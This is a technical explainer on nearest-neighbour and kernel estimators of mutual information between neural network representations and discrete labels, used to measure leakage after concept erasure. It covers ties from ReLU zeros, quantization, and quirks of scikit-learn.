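Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_z + 1) + ψ(n_w + 1)]

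In tests on normally distributed variables, the estimate converged to the true value as the sample grew. When the variables were independent, its average error was indistinguishable from zero at every sample size. Kraskov and colleagues found the same for uniform and exponential distributions. They conjectured that the estimator is exact for independent variables, a result they called "very surprising", but they had no proof.

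KSG is still a common choice. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) uses it to balance complexity and accuracy, noting that it is unclear which binning scheme is least biased.

### Why a label has no nearest neighbour

KSG requires a distance between any two values of each variable. If the label is gender, all people of the same gender are at distance zero from each other, so none of them is the nearest. The analyst also has to choose an arbitrary distance between different labels.

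The choice of label codes can determine the estimate. Suppose the analyst codes the two classes in the running example as 0 and 1 and runs KSG on 1,000 samples with k = 3. The third neighbour within a class is typically about 0.01 away or less, and points in the other class are at least 1 away, so they are too far to be neighbours and the estimate is sensible. If the codes are 0 and 0.000001 instead, the label hardly affects any distance. For practically every point, n_w + 1 is then N and n_z + 1 is k, so the four terms cancel to zero and the leak goes undetected, even though only the codes have changed.

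### Ross's estimator, step by step

Ross avoids measuring distances between labels. He uses the label only to decide which samples belong together, and measures distance in Z alone. For each sample i:

1. Take the samples with the same label as i, and find the k-th closest to i among them. Call the distance to it d.
2. Count the samples of any class within distance d of i, including that k-th neighbour but leaving out i itself. Call the count m_i.
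3. Compute ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m_i), where N_y is the number of samples with i's label.

The estimate, in nats, is the average of these values over all samples. In the case above, KSG with labels coded as 0 and 1 gives the same result, because n_w + 1 = N_y and n_z + 1 = m_i.

Take a sample of 20 biographies, 8 of them with the same label as biography i. With k = 3, suppose that the third-closest biography in the class is the sixth-closest overall, so m_i = 6. The constant 0.577 cancels, which leaves only sums of fractions:

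ψ(20) − ψ(8) = 1/8 + 1/9 + … + 1/19 ≈ 0.955

ψ(6) − ψ(3) = 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 0.783

The value for this biography is 0.955 − 0.783 ≈ 0.17 nats, or 0.25 bits. It is positive because biographies with i's label are more common near i than in the whole sample. Using simple frequencies in the density ratio would give (3/8)/(6/20) = 1.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.22. The digamma function corrects for drawing the ball just large enough to reach a particular sample, rather than fixing its size in advance.

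### Where the formula comes from

Mutual information is the average of ln [p(z|y)/p(z)], so the estimator needs two log densities at each point. Both come from the Kozachenko-Leonenko formula. In the class, the ball reaches the k-th neighbour out of N_y samples:

ln p(z|y) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(N_y) − ln V

In the full sample, the same ball reaches the m_i-th neighbour out of N samples:

ln p(z) ≈ ψ(m_i) − ψ(N) − ln V

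Subtracting the second line from the first gives Ross's formula. The volume cancels because both lines use the same ball. If both lines used the third neighbour instead, the two balls would differ in size, and each density would be an average over a different region of Z.

Sharing the ball also cancels part of the coarse-graining error, as the running example shows. Near z = 2, where class 1 ends, the ball extends into a region with no samples. The density isn't constant across the ball, and both formulas underestimate it by the same factor. This is because only class 1 is present, so m_i = k and the error cancels completely. Near z = 1, class 0 ends while class 1 continues, so the class density and the overall density change by different factors across the ball, and some error remains.

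With 1,000 samples and k = 3, only about one point in a hundred has a ball that crosses −1 or 1. The expected error at those points puts the average estimate about 0.002 bits below the true 0.311. Thirty equal-width bins lose 0.02 bits to merging, ten times as much. The neighbour estimate's error grows roughly in proportion to k, reaching about 0.015 bits at k = 30 and 0.05 bits at k = 100. Ross reports that this error was generally insignificant in his tests except in very small data sets.

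### What the estimator gives with no leak and with a complete one

For an erased representation, the most important property of Ross's estimator is that its average is zero when Z and Y are independent. Kraskov and colleagues could only conjecture this for KSG, but for Ross's estimator it follows from their formula for the average of ln p. If Z is independent of the label, a class has the same distribution as the whole sample, so a ball has the same probability p in both. The average of ln p is ψ(k) − ψ(N_y) when calculated from the class, and the average of ψ(m_i) minus ψ(N) when calculated from the full sample. These must be equal, so the terms in Ross's formula sum to zero on average.

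The argument doesn't assume a constant density anywhere. It holds for any sample size, any number of coordinates and any k smaller than the number of samples in the class, as long as no distances are tied. By contrast, a plug-in estimate from bins is too high on average even when there is no leak.

Four samples at 0, 1, 3 and 7, with two in each class, are enough to check this by hand. There are three ways to split them into pairs. With k = 1, a sample contributes 5/6 nats if the other sample in its class is its nearest neighbour, −1/6 if it is the second nearest and −2/3 if it is the third.

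| Classes | m_i for the samples at 0, 1, 3 and 7 | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 7} | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0.458 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 7} | 2, 3, 2, 2 | −0.292 |
| {0, 7} and {1, 3} | 3, 2, 1, 3 | −0.167 |

If the labels are unrelated to position, the three cases are equally likely and the estimates average exactly zero, although none of them is zero and two are negative. True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimator that averages zero when the true value is zero must sometimes return negative values, unless it always returns exactly zero. Holmes and Nemenman (2019) write in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data* that negative estimates "that fall within error bars of zero are acceptable".

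At the other extreme, the classes are so far apart that the k nearest neighbours of every sample share its label. Then m_i = k everywhere, the last two terms cancel, and the estimate is the average of ψ(N) − ψ(N_y), which is slightly above the label entropy. For two classes of 500 it is 1.0007 bits, and for two classes of 10 it is 1.04 bits, although mutual information with a two-valued label can't exceed 1 bit. The excess is approximately (C − 1)/(2N) nats for C classes, the same amount that the Miller-Madow correction adds to a plug-in label entropy.

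### How Ross tested it, and what he left out

Ross tested the estimator and binning on the same square-wave and Gaussian data sets. One label was twice as common as the second and five times as common as the third. He computed the estimate for a range of k values and compared the results with the exact value.

The estimates were consistently good when k was small. A larger k reduced the scatter but increased the coarse-graining error. Ross used k = 3, following the KSG paper. Some bin sizes beat the neighbour method on one of the two kinds of data set, but none did on both.

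These tests cover an easy case. Each data set had one continuous variable and three labels, and the variable's distribution had one of two simple shapes and depended on the label. An erased embedding has hundreds of coordinates and, if the eraser worked, almost no dependence on the label. The tests also don't cover labels with very few samples or repeated values, which violate the assumption of a continuous density.

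de Assis and de Assis (2018), in *Estimation of Transfer Entropy between Discrete and Continuous Random Processes*, come closer to the case of a weak leak. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one process helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second process's own past already reveals. It is the difference between two mutual informations, and they estimated both with Ross's method at k = 3 and with equal-count bins. In their simulation, a two-state process influenced a continuous one with adjustable strength. They ran it 50 times at each strength, with 1,000 time steps per run.

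When the influence was weak or absent, the median binned estimate was too high, while the median neighbour estimate stayed mostly within the theoretical bounds. When the influence was strong, both methods stayed within the bounds. Binned estimates had the smaller variance at every length de Assis and de Assis tried, from 50 to 5,000 steps. This fits the general pattern for binning, where repeated estimates can agree closely and still be wrong.

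### Choosing k

For KSG, Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4. A single neighbour makes the estimate noisy, and a large k increases the systematic error faster than it reduces the noise. For testing independence, they allow k as large as about half the sample, because the estimate has no systematic error when the variables are independent and a large k minimises the noise.

The same reasoning applies to Ross's estimator, since its average under independence is zero for any k smaller than the class size. But a large k also makes a real leak easier to miss. If two classes differ only in narrow stripes of Z, a ball that spans many stripes contains both classes in nearly their overall proportions, and the estimate falls towards zero. A result near zero at k = 500 therefore rules out broad differences between the classes but is little evidence against fine ones.

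Holmes and Nemenman propose a way to choose k from the data. For each candidate k, the analyst divides the sample into non-overlapping subsets, computes the estimate on each, and repeats this with smaller and smaller subsets. If the average estimate changes with subset size by much more than its standard deviation, the estimate is biased at that k. Among the remaining values of k, the analyst picks the one whose estimates vary least. Holmes and Nemenman developed the procedure for KSG, but it does not require a continuous second variable, so it can also be used with a discrete label if each subset still contains enough samples of every class.

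They tried it on 400 samples from two correlated normal variables with a true mutual information of 0.322 bits. With k = 20, the estimates were clearly too low in the smaller subsets. With k = 1, they were so noisy that some were negative. With k = 4, they showed little drift or scatter. For independent variables, the estimates were unbiased for every k they tried. They advise against extrapolating the drift to an infinite sample, as one can with a plug-in estimate, because nobody knows how the bias of KSG depends on N.

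In a single data set, a larger k doesn't necessarily give a lower estimate. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a test, reproduced in DragonFly BSD's *test mutual info*, with 1,000 points and two continuous features. It passes only if the estimates for both features are higher at k = 5, 7 and 9 than at k = 3. The densities here change gradually, so a larger ball reduces accuracy only slightly, and chance differences between the estimates can be larger than the coarse-graining error.

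Holmes and Nemenman also warn against bootstrapping, the usual way to get error bars, in which new samples are drawn from the original data with replacement. They generated 20 separate data sets of 200 points, each with a true value of 0.32 bits, and KSG with k = 1 gave 0.32 ± 0.12 bits. Bootstrapping just one of these data sets gave 1.32 ± 0.21 bits. Copies of a point are at distance zero from each other, which KSG treats as very fine structure. Ross's estimator has the same problem, because a copied biography keeps its label and so always has a neighbour with the same label at distance zero.

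### What common software computes

Most analysts who use Ross's estimator run it through scikit-learn, whose *mutual_info_classif* function takes a table of features and a discrete label and returns one estimate per feature, in nats, with k = 3 by default. The function never measures distances between whole vectors, so for a 768-dimensional BERT embedding it returns 768 estimates, one per coordinate, and none of them is the leakage I(Z;Y) of the whole representation. By default, it also treats every column of a dense table as continuous and every column of a sparse one as discrete.

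Before calculating the estimate, the function in scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py* divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, then adds random noise about ten billion times smaller than a typical value. Rescaling does not change Ross's estimate for a single coordinate, because that estimate depends only on the order of the distances. The noise breaks ties between repeated values, as Kraskov and colleagues recommend.

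If a class has too few members to provide k neighbours, the function lowers k for that class to the number of members minus one. It leaves out samples whose label occurs only once. It also replaces a negative result with zero.

The R package *knnmi* (Gregor, Bulekova and colleagues, 2024) also implements Ross's estimator for one coordinate at a time. It uses the same default of k = 3 and scales the data similarly, but adds less noise. Montilab's *knnmi* documentation attributes small deviations from scikit-learn's results to the different amounts of noise, but one of its examples shows a larger difference. The example has six values, three in each class, so each value has only two possible neighbours within its class. The documented result is 0.464 nats.

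A hand calculation reproduces this figure if the ball extends to the second classmate but the formula still uses ψ(3). Scikit-learn's rule uses ψ(2), which matches the neighbour actually used. The result is then −0.036, which scikit-learn would report as zero. ψ(3) exceeds ψ(2) by exactly 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. The package's R code, Boston University's *R/knnmi.R*, doesn't prevent this error because it only requires k to be smaller than the whole sample. The error disappears once every class has more than k members, so it only affects concepts with very rare values.

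### Setting negative estimates to zero

Replacing negative estimates with zero affects far more analyses. The explanation in the scikit-learn code is that true mutual information can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that the true value is close to zero and "replacing it by 0 is a reasonable strategy". For a single coordinate, this brings the estimate closer to the true value. But an average over many coordinates or repetitions is biased upward, because the replacement removes negative errors that would have offset the positive ones.

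In the four-sample example, scikit-learn would return 0.458, 0 and 0, which average 0.153 nats (0.22 bits), although the unmodified estimates average exactly zero.

The effect doesn't disappear in realistic samples. Suppose erasure has worked on all 768 coordinates of an embedding, and the estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 bits. Setting the negative estimates to zero raises the average to 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.004 bits. Adding more coordinates doesn't reduce this bias, because every coordinate has it. An analyst who added up the 768 values would get about 3 bits for a label that has at most 1 bit of entropy. More data reduces the bias slowly. Holmes and Nemenman find that the variance of KSG falls in proportion to 1/N, and if the same holds here, four times as many biographies would halve the bias.

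Replacing negative estimates with zero hardly affects coordinates that clearly leak the concept. If the true value is one standard deviation of the estimator above zero, the average estimate becomes about 8 percent too high, and at three standard deviations the excess is negligible. The bias is largest when the true value is zero, so it makes a successful eraser look less effective than it is.

In the example in scikit-learn's documentation, with 100 samples and ten features, six of the ten estimates are exactly zero, and a reader can't tell whether they were −0.001 or −0.1 before the function set them to zero. The function has no option to keep negative values, so an analyst who wants to average over coordinates has to copy the code and remove the call to max in the last line of the calculation.

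## What if the representation contains repeated values?

Ross's formula estimates density from the distance to a neighbour, so it only works if no two samples have exactly the same value of Z. Many representations don't meet this condition because their distributions have atoms (single values with positive probability), and samples that share an atom are at distance zero from each other.

### Where repeated values come from

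The exact zeros of ReLU units are the simplest case, and a single coordinate can be zero for half of the texts. Sparse autoencoders produce many more zeros. These networks rewrite an activation vector as a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero for any given text. Repeated values also occur outside machine learning. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) gives the example of HIV tests, which can't measure the amount of virus in blood below a threshold.

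Static word vectors such as GloVe give a word the same vector in every sentence. If each occurrence of a word is a sample, a common word contributes thousands of identical vectors, and the representation has a discrete distribution. Duplicate inputs also produce repeated values, since two copies of a biography get the same BERT vector. Rounding by the number format can create ties as well.

Two vectors tie only if all their coordinates match, so ReLU zeros rarely make whole vectors tie and are mainly a problem for estimates on one or a few coordinates. Repeated inputs and static vectors also affect estimates on whole vectors.

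### What happens to the neighbour formula at an atom

Suppose a ReLU unit is zero for 60 percent of the biographies in class 0 and 30 percent of those in class 1. When it is positive, its values have the same distribution in both classes, and the classes are equally common. The unit is then zero for 45 percent of all biographies. The only thing it reveals about the class is whether it is zero, so the leakage is

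I(Z;Y) = h(0.45) − ½ · [h(0.6) + h(0.3)] ≈ 0.993 − 0.926 = 0.067 bits

or 0.046 nats. An estimator has to get the atom right to find this leak.

A single atom is enough to show how Ross's formula fails. Take 100 copies of one word's vector, 60 of them from texts about women, and let sample i be one of the 60. With k = 3, the third-closest sample in the same class is at distance zero. But all 99 other copies are at distance zero as well, so m_i = 99. The last two terms of the formula are

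ψ(3) − ψ(99) ≈ −3.7

These two terms should estimate the logarithm of the class's share among nearby samples, which is ln 0.6 ≈ −0.5. The formula assumes the ball contains three samples from the class, but it contains 59. The error grows with the size of the atom. With 1,000 copies and the same proportions, the two terms give −6.0.

In a sample of 1,000 biographies from the ReLU example, about 450 values are zero, and the average estimate is about −2.0 nats, or −2.9 bits. If the software replaces negative estimates with zero, the analyst sees no leak.

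### Breaking ties with noise

Software often avoids this problem by adding tiny random noise to each value, as scikit-learn does. A function in the Python package latentmi adds noise of at most 10⁻¹⁰ by default, with the comment "small noise to break degeneracy".

Adding noise works surprisingly well for Ross's estimator. The noise spreads the atom into a narrow cloud of distinct values. Since the noise is unrelated to the label, both classes have the same distribution within the cloud, so the argument that the estimator averages zero under independence applies there. For the atom with 60 samples out of 100, the average of ψ(3) − ψ(m_i) becomes ψ(60) − ψ(100) ≈ −0.51, which is correct. In the ReLU example, the average estimate is then within about 0.001 bits of the true value.

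The noise has to be much smaller than the gaps between distinct values, or it mixes the repeated values with nearby activations. It also makes the result depend on the random seed. For each zero, the estimator uses a few neighbours whose positions are arbitrary, when it could simply count all the zeros.

Duplicated texts distort the estimate as bootstrapping does, and adding noise doesn't fix this because the copies stay close together. Suppose every biography appears twice in the data with the same label, and the representation leaks no information about the label. With two equally common classes and k = 3, Ross's estimate still averages about 0.37 bits, with or without noise. The analyst has to remove the duplicates before estimating mutual information.

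### An estimator that counts the atom

Gao and colleagues designed an estimator that works with the ties instead of breaking them. It goes through the following steps for each sample i:

1. Measure the distance to every other sample as the larger of the difference in Z and the difference in Y. Call the k-th smallest of these distances r.
2. If r is zero, let k_i be the number of other samples at distance zero. Otherwise, let k_i = k.
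3. Count the other samples whose Z is within r of sample i (n_z) and those whose Y is within r (n_y), including any at exactly r.
4. Compute ψ(k_i) + ln N − ln(n_z + 1) − ln(n_y + 1).

The estimate, in nats, is the average over all samples. The switch in step 2 corrects the failure described above. Suppose the word with 100 copies is in a dataset of 1,000 samples, with 500 in each class. A sample from the larger group then has k_i = 59, n_z = 99 and n_y = 499. This gives 0.16 nats for that sample, close to the 0.18 calculated directly from the frequencies.

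The printed algorithm does not specify whether a sample is counted as one of its own neighbours. The proof in the appendix includes only the other N − 1 samples, so the 1 added in step 4 stands for the sample itself.

Gao and colleagues point out that their method reduces to three older ones in special cases. If both variables are discrete and every combination is common, r is zero everywhere and the method gives the plug-in estimate. If both are continuous, there are no ties and the method becomes KSG. If the label is discrete and Z is continuous, a sample's k nearest neighbours all share its label once the data set is large enough, and the method becomes Ross's estimator.

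For small k, the last of these matches is only approximate. Ross uses ψ(m_i) where the printed formula has ln(m_i + 1), which is noticeably larger when m_i is around 6. With two equally common classes, k = 3 and no leak, Ross's estimate averages zero, but the printed formula averages about −0.27 nats, or −0.40 bits. More data doesn't reduce this bias, which is roughly −0.75/k nats. Shrinking it to 0.01 bits takes a k of about 100.

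This doesn't contradict the consistency theorem, which requires k to grow without limit as N does, while k · ln N / N goes to zero. The theorem also requires that only finitely many pairs of representation and label have positive probability. A ReLU unit with a two-valued label has only two such pairs, and a vocabulary of static vectors has finitely many. Finally, the absolute value of the log density ratio must have a finite average, which it always does when the label has finitely many values. Under these conditions, the average estimate converges to the true mutual information. For the variance to vanish as well, (k · ln N)² / N must go to zero. A referee of the paper by Gao and colleagues asked whether the estimator was also consistent for fixed k, as KSG is. The calculation above shows that the printed formula isn't when the label is discrete.

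### The four experiments

Gao and colleagues compared their estimator with KSG, KSG after adding Gaussian noise to the data, and binning on fixed and adaptive grids. They measured each method's mean squared error at different sample sizes, averaged over 250 trials.

| Experiment | Data | True value (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Half the pairs come from two normal variables with correlation 0.9, half from four atoms at (±1, ±1) | 1.29 | Only the new estimator's error fell as the sample grew |
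| II | A label with five equally common values 0 to 4, and a number drawn uniformly from the interval between the label and the label plus 2 | 1.05 | The new estimator did best; KSG is equivalent here |
| III | Two or three independent copies of experiment II, combined into vectors | 2.11 or 3.16 | Fixed bins did very badly; noisy KSG had a smaller error with three copies, but it depended heavily on the noise level |
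| IV | An exponential variable, and a Poisson count with that variable as its mean, replaced by 0 with probability 0 or 15 percent | 0.30 or 0.23 | Adaptive bins did about as well without the extra zeros; the new estimator did best with them |

Gao and colleagues miscalculate the true mutual information for the last case. They multiply 0.301 by 0.85 to get 0.256 nats, which would be right if an observer could tell the extra zeros from ordinary Poisson zeros. An observer can't, and the correct value is about 0.230 nats. Because they measure the estimators' errors against the wrong value, their results for this case don't show which estimator was most accurate.

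The experiments also provide little evidence about tie-breaking noise. The noise in experiment III had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7, which is large enough to blur labels that are only 1 apart, whereas noise of 10⁻¹⁰ would not blur them.

Of the four experiments, only experiment I has atoms and a density in the same coordinate, and both of its variables are mixtures. None of the experiments combines a ReLU-like coordinate with a discrete label, and none has true mutual information near zero, as a representation should after erasure. Gao and colleagues also used the estimator to select relevant features and to reconstruct gene networks from data with artificial zeros, where it outperformed the other estimators, but those tasks test only the ranking of the estimates.

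### Ties at a positive distance

The switch misses ties at positive distances. In the ReLU example, the third-closest same-class sample to one of the smallest positive activations may be a zero, and then all the zeros are at that same distance. Because the distance is positive, k_i stays at 3, while n_z jumps to more than 450, and the sample contributes about −4.5 nats. With two classes and k = 3, this happens to about three samples on average. In a data set of 1,000, these samples lower the estimate by about 0.02 bits, more than a quarter of the true leak.

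Mesner and Shalizi change the rule to cover such cases. They set k_i to the number of other samples at distance r or less. If k_i equals k, there is no tie, and the sample contributes

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(n_z) − ψ(n_y)

If k_i is larger than k, there is a tie, and it contributes

ln k_i + ln N − ln n_z − ln n_y

Using ψ consistently when there are no ties also removes most of the small-k bias. With a discrete label and a continuous Z, each sample's value then differs from its value in Ross's estimator by only about one over the size of its class.

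The table shows approximate average estimates for the ReLU example with 1,000 samples and k = 3, assuming the labels are far enough apart that neighbours come from the same class.

| Estimator | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.067 |
| Ross, ties left in place | −2.9 |
| Ross, with tiny noise | 0.07 |
| Gao and colleagues, as printed | −0.2 |
| Mesner and Shalizi | 0.07 |

Most of the error in the fourth row comes from the positive activations and the small k. The estimator handles the zeros themselves well.

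Mesner and Shalizi prove that their average estimate converges to the true value if k grows without limit and k/N goes to zero. They allow a countably infinite set of atoms, as long as it is nowhere dense in the space. They also require the density ratio to be bounded, which always holds for a label with finitely many values.

Their simulations used k = 7 and 100 data sets for each sample size from 100 to 1,000. They report that their estimator was more accurate than extensions of KSG and of the method of Gao and colleagues. However, their printed formula for the true value is wrong for the one simulation with atoms and a density in the same coordinate. A coefficient of 0.125 should be 0.25, so the formula gives 0.74 nats instead of 1.04.

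### A trap in coded labels

As with KSG, the label doesn't affect either of these estimates if its codes are too close together. Gao and colleagues' published implementation, *mixed KSG*, takes both variables as numeric arrays, and the obvious codes for two classes are 0 and 1.

This choice fails if the representations are far apart. Take vectors with 768 independent coordinates, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The typical Euclidean distance between two of them is √(2 · 768) ≈ 39. A label difference of 1 therefore never affects the combined distance. The k nearest neighbours are then simply the k nearest in Z, whatever their class. This gives n_z = k, and since all the other labels are within r, n_y = N − 1. With the formula of Gao and colleagues, every sample contributes

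ψ(k) + ln N − ln(k + 1) − ln N = ψ(k) − ln(k + 1)

or −0.46 nats at k = 3. The estimate is the same for a perfectly erased representation and for one that reveals the label completely.

The constant depends on how the software counts neighbours. If the code includes a sample in its own n_z and still adds 1, the result is −0.69 nats. The original KSG rule leaves out the k-th neighbour and gives exactly zero. An earlier version of the Python package infomeasure counts samples up to and including the k-th distance, and a later version offers both that rule and one that counts only samples closer than the k-th distance. An analyst who gets −0.46 nats will suspect a mistake, but one who gets zero may take it for perfect erasure.

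One remedy is to take neighbours only from the sample's own class, as Ross does. Another is to multiply the label codes by a number larger than any distance between two representations, which has the same effect if every class has more than k members. An analyst can check either remedy by running the estimator on the unerased vectors, where the estimated mutual information should be substantial.

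*Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* (Popescu, Gerhardus and Runge, 2023) reports the same problem in Mesner and Shalizi's estimator, which sets the distance between different categories to 1. If the continuous variables are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no two samples are more than 1 apart. If a sample's category has at most k members, every other sample then counts as its neighbour, and its local estimate is exactly zero. Popescu and colleagues instead make the distance between categories infinite and set k to a fixed fraction of the smallest category's size, so that every sample has enough neighbours.

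They tested both versions on conditional mutual information, which measures the dependence between two variables once a third is known. One simulation used data like those of experiment II, with independent coin flips as the third variable. With k set at 1 percent, the two versions performed about equally well. At 10 percent and above, the original version's estimates were biased towards zero, while the new version's were only slightly biased. Part of this advantage may come from a smaller k, since the new version sets k as a percentage of the smallest category rather than of the whole sample.

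Popescu and colleagues also tested for independence by comparing each estimate with estimates from shuffled data. When they scaled the variables to between 0 and 1, the original version detected fewer real dependencies as k increased. In one case, the estimates from the real and shuffled data were all exactly zero, so the test could not detect any dependence.

The choice of distance is still unsettled for these methods. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour tests are sensitive to both the distance metric and the number of neighbours, and typically need larger samples than other tests.

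### Treating the zeros separately

For a single coordinate with one known atom, an analyst can avoid these complications. Let A record whether Z is zero. Because A is a function of Z, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I(Z;Y) = I(A;Y) + P(Z ≠ 0) · I(Z;Y | Z ≠ 0)

The first part involves two discrete variables, so the plug-in estimate works, and with two classes its sampling bias is only about 1/(2N) nats. The second part involves only the positive activations, which have no ties, so Ross's estimator applies. In the ReLU example, the first part is 0.067 bits and the second is zero. The split also shows whether a leak comes from how often a unit is active or from how strongly it responds.

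*A Mutual Information estimator for continuous and discrete variables* (Coelho, Braga and Verleysen, 2016) describes an older method that adds discrete and differential entropies in a similar way. The method is designed for sets of features in which each one is either discrete or continuous. It doesn't work directly for a ReLU coordinate, because the coordinate is constant among the zeros, so its differential entropy there is minus infinity.

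They tested the method by selecting features for a classifier on 13 data sets. On a synthetic data set with a known rule, accuracy was 93 percent with their estimator and 86 percent when they binned the continuous features first. Like the feature selection by Gao and colleagues, this test doesn't measure how accurate the mutual information estimates are.

The split becomes impractical with many ReLU coordinates. Ten units have 1,024 possible patterns of zeros, each with its own continuous part, and most patterns would contain too few samples.

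### Kernel density estimates

Kernel density estimation fixes the distance instead of the number of neighbours. The simplest version estimates the density at a point as the share of the other samples within a given distance, called the bandwidth, divided by the volume of that region. Smoother kernels give nearby samples more weight than distant ones. Putting these estimates of p(z|y) and p(z) into the formula for mutual information gives a plug-in estimate without bin edges. Kernel density estimation can also supply a training loss for an eraser.

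Choosing the bandwidth poses the same dilemma as choosing the bin width. *Ensemble Estimation of Mutual Information* (Moon, Sricharan and Hero, 2017) shows that with the best single bandwidth, the bias for a representation with d coordinates shrinks only in proportion to 1/N^(1/(d+1)). With nine coordinates, ten times as much data reduces the bias by about 20 percent.

Moon and colleagues reduce the bias by computing the estimate at 30 to 60 different bandwidths and taking a weighted sum. The bias is approximately a sum of powers of the bandwidth with unknown coefficients. Even without knowing the coefficients, an analyst can choose weights that add up to 1 and make the largest of these terms cancel. The weights don't depend on the sampled values, so they can be computed in advance. Cancelling the terms completely usually makes the variance very large, so Moon and colleagues accept a small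 remaining bias and limit the size of the weights.

If the densities are smooth enough, the mean squared error of the weighted sum falls in proportion to 1/N for any number of coordinates. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Mesner and Shalizi prove a rate for their mutual information estimators. Moon and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, the estimate follows a normal distribution around its own average. This helps with error bars, but they would not include any remaining bias.

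The smoothness condition requires the densities to have at least d derivatives, or more than d/2 in a second version of the method. For a BERT vector, either version requires several hundred. The densities must also stay above a positive minimum wherever they are not zero. Even the running example from the earlier sections fails the smoothness condition, because its overall density jumps at ±1.

Moon and colleagues extend the method to mixed data, meaning vectors in which some coordinates are discrete and others continuous. The extension doesn't cover a coordinate with an atom. In the ReLU example, the problem comes from their bandwidths, which are wider for the density within a class than for the overall density because a class has fewer samples. This makes sense for a continuous variable, since both estimates approach the true densities. At an atom, the number of samples within the bandwidth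 hardly changes as the bandwidth grows, so dividing by a larger volume makes the estimate of the class density too small.

With two equally common classes, the volumes differ by a factor of √2, so every zero contributes about 0.35 nats too little. Zeros make up 45 percent of the sample, so the estimate is too low by about 0.16 nats, more than three times the leak. The weights can't cancel this error because it is the same at every bandwidth in the ensemble and at every sample size, but using the same bandwidth for both densities would remove it.

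Their experiments used distributions without atoms. They ran 200 trials per setting, with three or six classes and normal distributions truncated to a cube in four, six or nine dimensions. The weighted sum had a smaller error than a single kernel estimate, especially with more samples and more dimensions. But they measured a Rényi version of mutual information, which replaces the logarithm with a power, and did not compare the method with a nearest-neighbour estimator, so the experiments are weak evidence about how well the method would measure leakage in bits.

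## What changes when activations are quantized?

Activations are quantized when a model or its number format rounds them to a finite set of values. As with binning, the rounded vector Q(Z) is a function of Z, so I(Q(Z);Y) can't exceed I(Z;Y). Unlike binning done only for analysis, rounding in the system can discard the original values, so that no later computation or analysis can use them.

### Rounding by the system and bins chosen by the analyst

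If a developer erases gender from a set of embeddings, rounds every coordinate to 8 bits and publishes only the rounded vectors, I(Q(Z);Y) is the leakage of the release, because outsiders have access only to those vectors. If other teams can still query the full-precision vectors, or a later layer of the model reads them, I(Q(Z);Y) is only a lower bound on the leakage from the full-precision vectors.

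*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) describes a scheme in which k bits give 2^k evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest activation. The table applies it to the running example, where class 0 is uniform on [−1, 1] and class 1 on [−2, 2].

| Bits per activation | Distinct values | Leakage of the rounded value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.191 |
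| 4 | 16 | 0.287 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.310 |
| no rounding | unlimited | 0.311 |

Eight-bit rounding removes only about 0.001 bits of the leak, so it offers no protection here. One-bit rounding removes the whole leak because it keeps only the sign. With other distributions, one bit can keep most of a leak. If two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same variance and different means, a threshold halfway between the means preserves at least 2/π (about 64 percent) of the information, according to *Information-Distilling Quantizers*.

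Rounding can also undo linear erasure. Suppose an activation is always 0.4 in class 0, and is 0 or 0.8 with equal probability in class 1. Both classes have a mean of 0.4, so a linear probe detects no difference between them. After rounding to whole numbers, the activation is always 0 in class 0, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in class 1, so the means are now 0 and 0.5. The leakage has fallen from 1 bit to 0.311 bits, but a linear probe can now use it. A developer who relies on a guarantee of linear erasure should check that it holds for the rounded vectors.

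An analyst can't tell from the term "8-bit model" which values are available. Some systems store only their weights in 8 bits and compute activations at higher precision. Others round the activations but keep a separate scale for each vector, and that scale can also carry information about the concept. In the running example, if each activation is treated as a vector with one entry and divided by its own absolute value, only its sign remains. The sign carries no information about the concept because all 0.311 bits are in the scale, |Z|.

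### How often rounded activations tie

An 8-bit integer can take 256 values. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. It can represent about 65,000 finite values, with 128 from each power of two up to the next. Neighboring values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 1/256 apart between 0.5 and 1. Most of these values are so large or so close to zero that an activation rarely takes them.

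In the running example, the probability that two activations have the same value is about 1 in 1,000 in bfloat16 and about 1 in 200 in the 8-bit format. Each activation in a sample of 1,000 can match any of 999 others, so about 58 percent share their bfloat16 value with at least one other, and about 96 percent share their 8-bit value. In a sample of 98,000, nearly all activations tie in either format. Converting the values back to 32 bits before the analysis doesn't remove the ties, because equal values stay equal.

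Whole vectors tie far less often than single coordinates. If coordinates were independent, about one pair of vectors in a million would match on two bfloat16 coordinates, and about one in a billion on three. A set of 98,000 vectors contains about 4.8 billion pairs, so a few would still match on three coordinates, but practically none would match on four. With 8-bit values, it would take five coordinates to make ties that rare. Real coordinates are correlated, which makes matches more likely, but an embedding has hundreds of them, so a tie between whole embeddings usually points to a repeated text.

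For a single 8-bit coordinate, the analyst can count how often each of the 256 values occurs with each label. With a two-valued label, the plug-in bias is 0.18 bits for 1,000 samples but only about 0.002 bits for 98,000. A bfloat16 coordinate distributed as in the running example would take about 2,500 different values in the 98,000 samples, which gives a bias of about 0.02 bits. An estimator that handles ties is the better choice for such a coordinate.

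### The dispute over compression in networks

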